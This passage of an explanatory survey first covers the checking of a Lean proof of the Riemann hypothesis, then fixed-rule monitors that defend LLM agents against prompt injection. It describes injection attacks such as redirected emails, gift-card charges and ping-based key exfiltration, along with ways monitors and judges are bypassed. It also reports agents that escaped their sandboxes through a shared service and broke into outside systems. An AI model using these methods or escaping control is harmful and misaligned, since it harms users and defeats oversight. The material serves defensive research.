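The excluded negative numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long known. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes it. Anyone who trusts Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function can read the whole statement in a minute.

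Compiling 17 million lines requires a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A project can also compile without errors only because the build leaves out the file with the main theorem, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells users to check for this. In the Riemann case, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

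Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log of the checks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran them with Claude Code. The log shows the position at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted all | Finished around 18:17 |
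| Nanoda, full export | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, full export | Accepted | 3¼ minutes on 64 threads |
| Con-leche, comparing statements | All five main theorems matched | Finished at 21:19 |
| Lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all | Finished around 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel, full export | No result yet | Still running on one thread |

Comparing the statements answered Buzzard's third question. Members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that stated the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out an altered Mathlib in which "Riemann hypothesis" meant something easier to prove.

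For the last question, Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Several checkers then examined the exported proof, which was about 62 gigabytes. Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps but passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean refused the proof because they did not support one kind of data type in it, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. Refusals like these are not evidence against the proof, since a checker that stops at something it can't handle is incomplete, though still sound.

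By the next day, the official kernel, con-ron, and several checkers written by other people had also accepted the export. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

Claude had helped to find the Riemann proof, written con-leche and run Sutherland's checks, but the checking did not depend on Claude alone. People wrote Lean's kernel and nanoda, and con-leche's verdict rests on a proof that Lean's kernel checked. Sutherland published the exported Riemann proof and instructions for repeating the checks. Repeating them with con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory. An error in the Riemann proof would have to get past all of these programs, including one whose algorithm provably cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent.

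### Proof without understanding

The certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. Alpöge wrote that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, far more than anyone could read closely. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a stricter view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and would not claim to know they are true before studying the arguments. Mathematicians already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read, but someone usually understands those proofs and can answer questions about them, reuse their methods or notice that they prove more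 than their authors realized.

An AI can write a readable account to go with the Lean code, but Lean doesn't check that account. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean proofs of an OpenAI result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the two did not correspond. A model translating an argument into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works, so the written proof can be wrong even when the theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid.

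Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't tell us how often translations go wrong in practice. Written proofs by AI do contain ordinary mistakes. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. So someone who wants to learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true will need an explanation that people have checked step by step, even though the theorem itself is no longer in doubt.

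## How do fixed rules decide which actions an agent may take?

An *agent* is a language model that acts through software tools. It sends emails and moves money as it works, and some of those actions can't be undone, so the decider has to check each action before it happens. A proof can be checked later, because it has no effect until someone relies on it.

The model in such a system only writes text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The application gives the model a list of tools, such as one that sends an email to a given address. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model gives a final answer. Proposing an action is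 therefore already separate from carrying it out, but in this basic loop the application runs every call it can parse, without checking whether the call should be allowed.

*Prompt injection* exploits this. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the newest email to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email's instruction as one stream of text, and it may follow either. Simon Willison, the software developer who named the attack, knows of no reliable way to make a model obey one kind of text and ignore instructions in another. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is not enough, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

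Newer models fall for known attacks much less often. In tests by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026), injections succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. But these were standard benchmark attacks. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (*Language-Based Agent Control*, 2026) note that OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

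A *reference monitor* is a component that every action must pass through and that the model can't alter. It applies a *policy*, a set of rules for allowing or blocking actions, and it blocks a forbidden call whatever led the model to propose it.

### One call, from proposal to refusal

LeanGuard, which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built in the proof assistant Lean, is a reference monitor for tool calls. In their example, a shop's customer wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one. A tool result contains an injected note, which claims that the customer has approved the exchange and leads the agent to charge the difference to an attacker's gift card. The call then goes through these steps:

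1. The model proposes an ordinary tool call to exchange the item and charge the gift card.
2. LeanGuard intercepts the call and checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form.
3. It collects evidence from the shop's database, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account, and from its own log of earlier events. Text in tool results doesn't count as evidence, so the note's claim about approval has no effect.
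4. It checks the call against the policy. Two requirements fail, because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the gift card is not on the account.
5. It refuses the call and returns the failed rules with a hint to ask the customer.

If the customer then confirms a corrected exchange on a screen that the model doesn't control, the agent can send the new call. The confirmation covers only that exact exchange and works only once. LeanGuard logs the call before running the tool. If the payment system fails to respond, the agent can't charge the customer again while it's unclear whether the first charge went through.

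LeanGuard allows a call only if

at least one permit covers it, every requirement that applies is met, no prohibition applies, and no rule fails to evaluate.

The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose a policy allows a refund when the order is not marked as refunded. If the order's record is missing, LeanGuard treats that as an error and refuses the refund. A poorly written program might allow the refund because it found no mark.

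### Rules about earlier actions

Whether a call is acceptable can depend on what happened before it. LeanGuard's rules can therefore refer to the previous relevant event, to anything that happened at least once, or to a condition that has held ever since some event. One of the retail rules, in simplified notation, is

change(order) requires once(the agent read the status of the same order).

The words "the same order" matter, because otherwise reading one order's status would unlock changes to all the others.

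Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's decision procedure follows the formal meaning of these rules for every policy and every history. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proofs. The proof can't establish that the rules match what the shop intended. A language model helped draft the rules, and people corrected them. The policies for three kinds of business took 583 lines of Lean.

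The team tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. They used five open Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters.

| | No monitor | Refusal only | Refusal with failed rules and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations in which a language model judge saw a broken rule | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

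Without a monitor, at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. None did with LeanGuard, which by design runs only the calls its policy allows. The judge's figures are a more independent test because the judge worked from the benchmark's written policy instead of the Lean version. Some problems it still found involved requirements missing from the Lean rules, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early. The judge was also wrong in some cases, partly because it could not see all the evidence LeanGuard used.

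A model can sometimes correct a refused call. Giving the model the reason for a refusal raised the number of refused actions that it later completed properly from 34 to 48. Lean can also look for a correction itself by trying similar calls and returning one with a proof that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, Lean can replace a payment of 70 with one of 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

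Of 1,613 refusals, only 252 were due to argument values, the kind of problem that editing a call can fix. Lean found a correction for 88 of these, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded refusals, so they could not measure whether it helps agents finish more tasks.

They also tested LeanGuard against attacks, using a benchmark called DTap. Direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the agent, succeeded 57.9% of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. The success rate of instructions hidden in data fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the policy allowed agents only to read, so they also failed most legitimate tasks that required a change, and their success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecoms tasks are a fairer test because they rarely required changes. On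 those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and success on harmless tasks was unaffected. In the attacks that still succeeded, the harm was in what the agent told the user, which LeanGuard doesn't check because it monitors only tool calls.

In *VerAct*, Nguyen compared a separate symbolic check of constraints, such as medication limits, spending thresholds and steps that must come first, with the simpler design of having the model check its own actions. Self-checking reduced performance by 41%, mostly because the models confused the order of events or made arithmetic mistakes. With the symbolic check, agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and violated no constraints. Ordinary programs are best at arithmetic and ordering, so the result is weaker evidence about rules that require judgement.

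### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

A rule can enforce a spending limit by checking only the payment and the account. But whether an agent may send a document to an address can depend on who supplied the address, which the tool call doesn't show. Other defences therefore limit what untrusted text can influence.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on this principle. Each forbids something that an ordinary agent can do.

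| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't see the results of its actions and can only pick from a fixed list | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't change the list of planned actions | Use a calendar entry to alter an email to the user's boss, but not its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads an outside document can't take harmful actions, and its answer must be harmless, such as yes or no | Make a file count as an invoice |
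| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read untrusted data, and the model that reads it has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted data can't add steps to a program that a model has already written | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The model can't see the user's message when it writes the final reply | Influence the database query made from that message |

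The last pattern is for cases where the user is the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

These restrictions work even if every injected instruction misleads the model, but they prevent the agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

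It can be hard to judge how tight a restriction must be. "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" gives the example of a coding agent that sees outside documentation only as a list of function names, each at most 30 characters long. In a blog post about the paper, Willison (2025) wonders whether even that is safe, since an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which hints at a command that deletes files.

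### Sending Bob a document

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023. In March 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that separating the two models was not enough, and presented CaMeL, a system designed to address this weakness.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. A privileged model, which sees only this request and descriptions of the tools, turns it into a program like this one:

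```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the notes or the answers, so nothing in the notes can add a step to the program.

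Now suppose an attacker who can edit the notes adds a false address for Bob. The quarantined model returns that address, all five steps run as planned, and the document goes to the attacker. The injection didn't need to change the plan, because the plan was already to send the document to whatever address the model returned.

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may read it:

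| Value | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|
| `notes` | Came from a file that other people can edit |
| `name` and `address` | Came from `notes`, so an outsider may have chosen them |
| `document` | Came from the user's files, with a list of people who may read it |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy for `send_email` might require the recipient to be a known contact or someone already allowed to read the document. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user.

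The records don't show whether an address is genuine, since both genuine and false addresses come from the notes. If Bob is a new client whose address appears nowhere else, CaMeL will also block the legitimate email. The policy also lets the attacker have some influence over `name`, and the agent could send Bob the wrong document if he is allowed to read it.

The design also helps protect privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so it can be a small model that runs on the user's own computer. The company that runs the privileged model then never sees the user's files.

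### How well CaMeL works

The usual benchmark is *AgentDojo*, which has 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and 629 security tests. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites 67%, the figure from the first version of the CaMeL paper.

Other teams have confirmed CaMeL's security but usually found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. That team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, which may have hurt its performance. Zhou and colleagues, who also have a competing system, ran CaMeL on the 21 workplace-chat tasks with four recent models. It completed 4 to 6 of them with policy checks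 on and 13 to 17 with the checks off. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning on the checks halved the completion rate on the banking tasks.

The type of task may explain part of this. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see some data before it knows what to do. About 43% of the banking and chat tasks are of this kind, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An agent that commits to a program in advance has to anticipate whatever it might find.

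With the policy checks off, CaMeL's program still prevents injected text from adding steps, but nothing stops the attack on Bob's address. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL this way on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss may therefore shrink as models get better at writing the programs, but these figures exclude any further loss from the policy checks.

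CaMeL also takes more computation and more preparation. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an agent that operated a computer through its screen used 1.88 times as many tokens with a CaMeL-style design as without one. The privileged model has to write code that handles each tool's results before seeing any of them, so someone must document their format in advance. Someone must also write a policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect these policies to lead to duplicated and inconsistent rules in companies with hundreds of tools.

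### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's record-keeping is a form of *information-flow control*, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and uses those labels to restrict where the data may go. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the same idea to an agent that still chooses its steps one at a time.

In FIDES, every piece of data has two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

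readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one report, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

The conversation with the model has labels too, which take into account everything the model has read. Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two basic policies:

- A call with real consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model decided on it in a trusted conversation and its arguments are trusted.
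- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data may read it.

These rules severely limit an ordinary agent. Once the model reads one untrusted email, the whole conversation counts as untrusted, so the agent can't make a payment. Checks based on these two policies reduced the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed from 99% to 38%, and the share of chat tasks from 93% to 20%.

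FIDES reduces the damage by hiding untrusted results. It stores them in memory and shows the model only a variable name, which the model can pass to other tools. This is enough for forwarding an email, but not for a request such as "if any of my last three emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", because the agent has to learn something from the emails before it can decide what to do.

For such cases, FIDES can ask a quarantined model a question and use constrained decoding to limit the answer to yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the main model reading it. The policy has to permit this, because an untrusted answer influences an action.

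In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. None succeeded against FIDES with its checks on, after the team excluded three cases it considered wrongly scored. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of the tasks in each group. With o1, an early reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Current models would probably do better.

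In this test, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. They could therefore base the labels on known attacks, whereas outside a benchmark someone has to guess where attacks will come from.

### Where the tracking stops

Following data through a program is harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues give an example in which CaMeL's interpreter misses a leak. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if an account balance is above some threshold, because the email would reveal something about the balance. But consider this version:

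```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and CaMeL marks it as secret. The next line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true. CaMeL doesn't mark `rich` as secret, because it marks a variable only when a secret causes it to change. The email therefore goes out and reveals that the balance is high.

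An attacker can't easily exploit this. They would have to influence the user's request itself, because the privileged model writes the program before any untrusted data is read. Garby and colleagues' remedy is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved in Lean that, apart from explicit exceptions, secret inputs can affect public results only through whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 2 of 1,296 attacks on an agent written in this language still succeeded. The theorem doesn't rule that out, because it covers how labels spread, not whether a particular policy is strict enough.

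Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical gap that appears when agents delegate work to each other. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no data policies, and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent read the database, a second sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

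The instruction didn't affect the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator, because their privileged models never received it. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model received the injected instruction and added the email.

The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. In multi-CaMeL, the team's extension of CaMeL, the interpreter refuses to send another agent any instruction that contains text from a tool result. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Standard attacks therefore rarely exploit the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

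Zhou and colleagues avoid such gaps by writing the whole application, including the code that connects its agents, in one language with a strict type checker. In their system, ELBA, the model writes a program in Haskell, which runs only if it passes the type checker. One agent compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only a special type of entry, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create one. Milner protected theorems in the same way in the 1970s. ELBA produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002.

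In the security test, whenever an agent read an injected instruction, the researchers deleted its real task and left only the attacker's text, so the test didn't depend on the model being fooled. Without a policy, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policy on, none succeeded in 735 attacks on each of four models.

### Rules in products

Most of these systems are research prototypes, and widely used agents tend to have cruder rules. Zhou and colleagues describe two layers of restrictions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The operating system limits which files and network connections the agent can use, and a permission system compares each command with a list of text patterns or asks the user to approve it.

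Rules that match the text of a command can miss forbidden actions. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code made it compare only the first part of a compound command with its list of forbidden commands. Given `cd project && rm -r data`, it would have checked the harmless change of folder and missed the deletion. Even a correct matcher can miss a forbidden action inside another program. For example, a rule against reading a file may not recognize a command that starts Python and has Python open the file. The operating system's restrictions can still block this, because they apply whenever a program tries to open the file.

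Google's Chrome browser uses Agent Origin Sets to limit which websites its agent may read or change. This limit is fairly coarse, since it controls where the agent can go more than what it does there.

Oracle has published a reference architecture for business software, not a finished product, and its design is closer to LeanGuard. In its example, a user asks an agent to clean up unused cloud computers, and the agent proposes deleting several that are mostly idle. Software converts each proposed deletion into structured facts, such as the type of machine, its tags and whether anyone has approved the change. A decision engine compares these facts with the company's rules, one of which forbids deleting a production machine without an approved change request. If there is no approved request, the engine refuses the deletion and returns the rule that forbids it. But the engine relies on people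 to record which machines are in production, so a production machine with the wrong tag could still be deleted.

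## Which harmful actions do fixed rules let through?

A monitor such as LeanGuard blocks every call that its policy forbids, but some harmful actions break no rule, and others never reach the monitor. There are also policies that no monitor can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program. The answer was at most *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. When a run σ breaks a safety property, it does so at some definite step i, after which nothing can put it right:

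every run that begins with the first i steps of σ also breaks the policy.

The rule "no message after reading a file" is a safety property, and a monitor for it needs only two states. The monitor starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if the program tries to send anything.

"Every customer who pays gets served" is not a safety property, because a seller who has taken the money might still deliver, so at no point has the seller definitely broken the promise. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but it can't make the seller deliver. Adding a deadline would turn the promise into a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later refined the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the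 actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

A monitor also cannot enforce secrecy exactly. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor checks only one run. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every message after the program reads the secret, which also blocks harmless messages.

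A monitor that can change a program's actions can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses "edit automata", which can suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor can enforce "every payment is followed by a confirmation" by holding back each payment while the program carries on as if it had gone through. When the program confirms the payment, the monitor releases both. Holding back an action doesn't work for something like sending an email, because the monitor can't fake the recipient's reply.

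Many of an agent's actions are like that email. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that a gate that must decide before each irreversible action can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose history it can track. The payment rule is not one of these. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. The practical solution is to require the confirmation before the payment, which makes the rule a safety property.

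Checking the rules themselves can be impossible too. If a policy language has two counters that can go up and down, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it will ever block anything. Spending caps avoid this problem because their counters only go up.

### When a rule depends on a judgement

These results assume that the monitor can tell whether each condition holds, which is realistic for a spending cap. But "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires judging whether a text contains personal data, and a language model usually makes that judgement. The model scores each action, and the gate blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that the available information limits how good this trade-off can be, and that combining judges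 with the same information can't raise that limit.

Small error rates also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge accepts 5% of forbidden actions, an attacker with 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Ray ran a small agent through 949 attacked tasks without a gate and with each of two judges:

| | No gate | 7-billion-parameter judge | 3-billion-parameter judge |
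|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Calls blocked | – | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge looks much safer mainly because it blocked most calls. The larger one's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

Attackers can also target the judge. In a separate test, adding a 16-token note about an administrator's approval to the text the judges read raised the rate at which 8 of 11 judges missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points.

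Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse. When Ray compared the same 389 tasks with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. Replaying recorded calls through a gate therefore can't show how well it will work in use.

### Permitted actions with harmful content

A policy can allow an agent to write a report, but it usually can't check whether the report is true. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested prompt injections on 13 tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The strictest of the four monitors allowed only the calls that the user's task needed and restricted where confidential data could go.

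With this monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of 156 attacks, and the larger one in 84%. The monitor let through 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. All 14 were the same attack, which made the agent put a false statement in a pressure report. The policy allowed the agent to write that report, so how often the attack got through depended on how often the model followed the attacker's instructions.

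The real number of false reports may be higher, because the scoring counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase. The test's design also partly guaranteed the monitor's success against the other attacks, because the monitor's policy and the scoring used the same list of authorized actions.

Stricter rules stop most other attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 attack variants, including file paths that lead out of a permitted folder. A list of permitted tools would let through 27 of them, simple checks on the arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and the task-specific monitor 1. But checking a file name or an address cannot detect a false sentence in the file.

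One remedy is to ask a person to approve even low-risk actions once the agent has read untrusted content. This was tested only in a simulation, in which the model obeyed every injection and tried every available attack. Human review cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23% to 9%, but required about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. Asking for approval only for the most dangerous tools made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked every dangerous attack.

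In the simulation, reviewers were assumed to catch 90% of bad actions before fatigue set in. A real reviewer can catch a false pressure report only by knowing the true pressure. Having ordinary code copy the sensor reading into the report would be safer, but that works only for facts a program can look up.

### Effects that never appear as tool calls

Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how Claude Code's rules once missed a way to send data. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping an address containing them.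 Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

Scripts create a more general gap. Suppose a project requires the agent to run the tests before committing code. If the agent puts the commit in a script and later runs the script, a monitor that checks tool calls receives only the script's name, not the commit command.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks such rules inside the operating system instead. The tool labels the agent's process and passes the label on to every program the agent starts, so it can detect the commit however the agent triggers it. It also records whether the tests have passed since the last change to the code. When an action breaks a rule, the tool can block the action, end the process or only send a warning, and it reports the rule to the agent.

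Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and made five test runs for each, three that broke the rule and two that followed it. They counted a violation as resolved only if the agent then complied.

| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
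| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The three systems that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but they caught almost no violations hidden inside another file. Without its explanations, ActPlane still detected 75% of violations, but the agent complied after fewer than a third of those. ActPlane slowed replayed agent work by 1.9% and compiling Linux, a much heavier job, by at most 8.4%.

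An agent can still avoid a rule that names the `git` program by writing its own version of Git, though ActPlane would detect that program's file and network operations. ActPlane also doesn't inspect what files contain.

Fixed rules can also let through harmful actions that use permitted services. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access but could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents used it to communicate with each other and to send requests to the wider internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them. A monitor inside each sandbox could have detected only connections to a permitted service, so the service itself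 needed rules about what agents could use it for.

### Changes between the check and the action

An action can become unacceptable after the monitor checks it but before it happens. For example, the monitor may accept a payment, and a manager may then withdraw approval before the money moves.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) adds a second check at the moment of execution. When an action passes the first check, the system issues a single-use token that cryptographically ties together the exact action, the permissions that justified it and a random number. Just before the action takes effect, a trusted component recomputes the token from the current action and permissions. The action goes ahead only if the two tokens match and the random number has not been used before.

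Shu tested this on 10,302 proposed actions from AgentDojo by simulating changes after the first check. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid.

| What the system checks again before execution | Invalid actions executed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The action only | 61% |
| The permissions only | 39% |
| Both | 0% |

Every version carried out all 5,899 actions that were still valid. The changes were artificial, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

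On a broader set of 2,560 attacks from another research team, the full version still allowed 25% of the invalid actions. Most of the actions it allowed depended on facts that the token left out, such as where the data had come from. Including too much can also cause errors, as when an earlier version rejected valid actions because it compared an internal identifier that could change while the permissions stayed the same. The second check's accuracy therefore depends on which facts people choose to include.

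An approval that doesn't specify the action is risky even if nothing else changes. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), Alice approves a reply, and the system takes this as permission for the agent's next email, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can make the agent email Alice's private data, which uses up the approval, so the system then blocks her real reply. Approving the exact text prevents this, though an attacker who can time the reply precisely may still learn whether the private data is identical to the approved text.

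### Intentions that no rule captures

People usually state what they want in ordinary language, such as "do not share sensitive data". What counts as sensitive depends on context, and formal policy languages have no concept of sensitivity. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task comes from its user and may change partway through.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating such instructions into formal policies automatically and verifying the translation. Ideally, the instruction and the policy would agree about every action in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check that directly, because the instruction is ambiguous, so the proposal leaves three problems open:

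- Someone has to define what words like "sensitive" and "trusted" refer to in a particular system.
- Comparing an instruction with a policy is itself unreliable, though restricting how people phrase instructions might help.
- The translator needs a limit on how far its policy can depart from the instruction, and it has to update the policy as the task changes.

Zheng and colleagues' survey of the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular projects suggests how much such a translator could cover. Of 1,361 rules, 17% concerned only reasoning or style, which no monitor of actions can check. Another 38% required inspecting what files contain. The remaining 45% concerned single actions or the order of several actions, which ActPlane can handle. But most rules that a system could in principle check lacked necessary details. For instance, "Run the full test suite" doesn't include the command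 to run.

A coding agent running GPT-5.5 read the projects, filled in such details and translated all 607 rules into a form that ActPlane accepted, for about three cents each. ActPlane's acceptance shows that the rules were well formed, but not that they were right. In the test of 38 rules, which a different model translated, overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 wrongful disruptions, and overly narrow ones missed violations. When that model revised its rules using information about what had gone wrong in the 28 unresolved violations, the revised rules resolved 26 of them. They were tested on the same runs, so the improvement on new ones would probably be smaller.

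ActPlane limits the damage from bad translations by letting a running agent add restrictions but not remove those that were in place when it started. This doesn't help if one of the original rules is wrong.

### A guarantee or a low success rate

Researchers who use fixed rules try to prove that a whole class of attacks is impossible, while those who build detectors or train models to resist injections measure how often attacks succeed. A perfect test result is weaker than a proof, because even if none of 156 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be nearly 2%. Attackers also adapt to each defence. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues that broke 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

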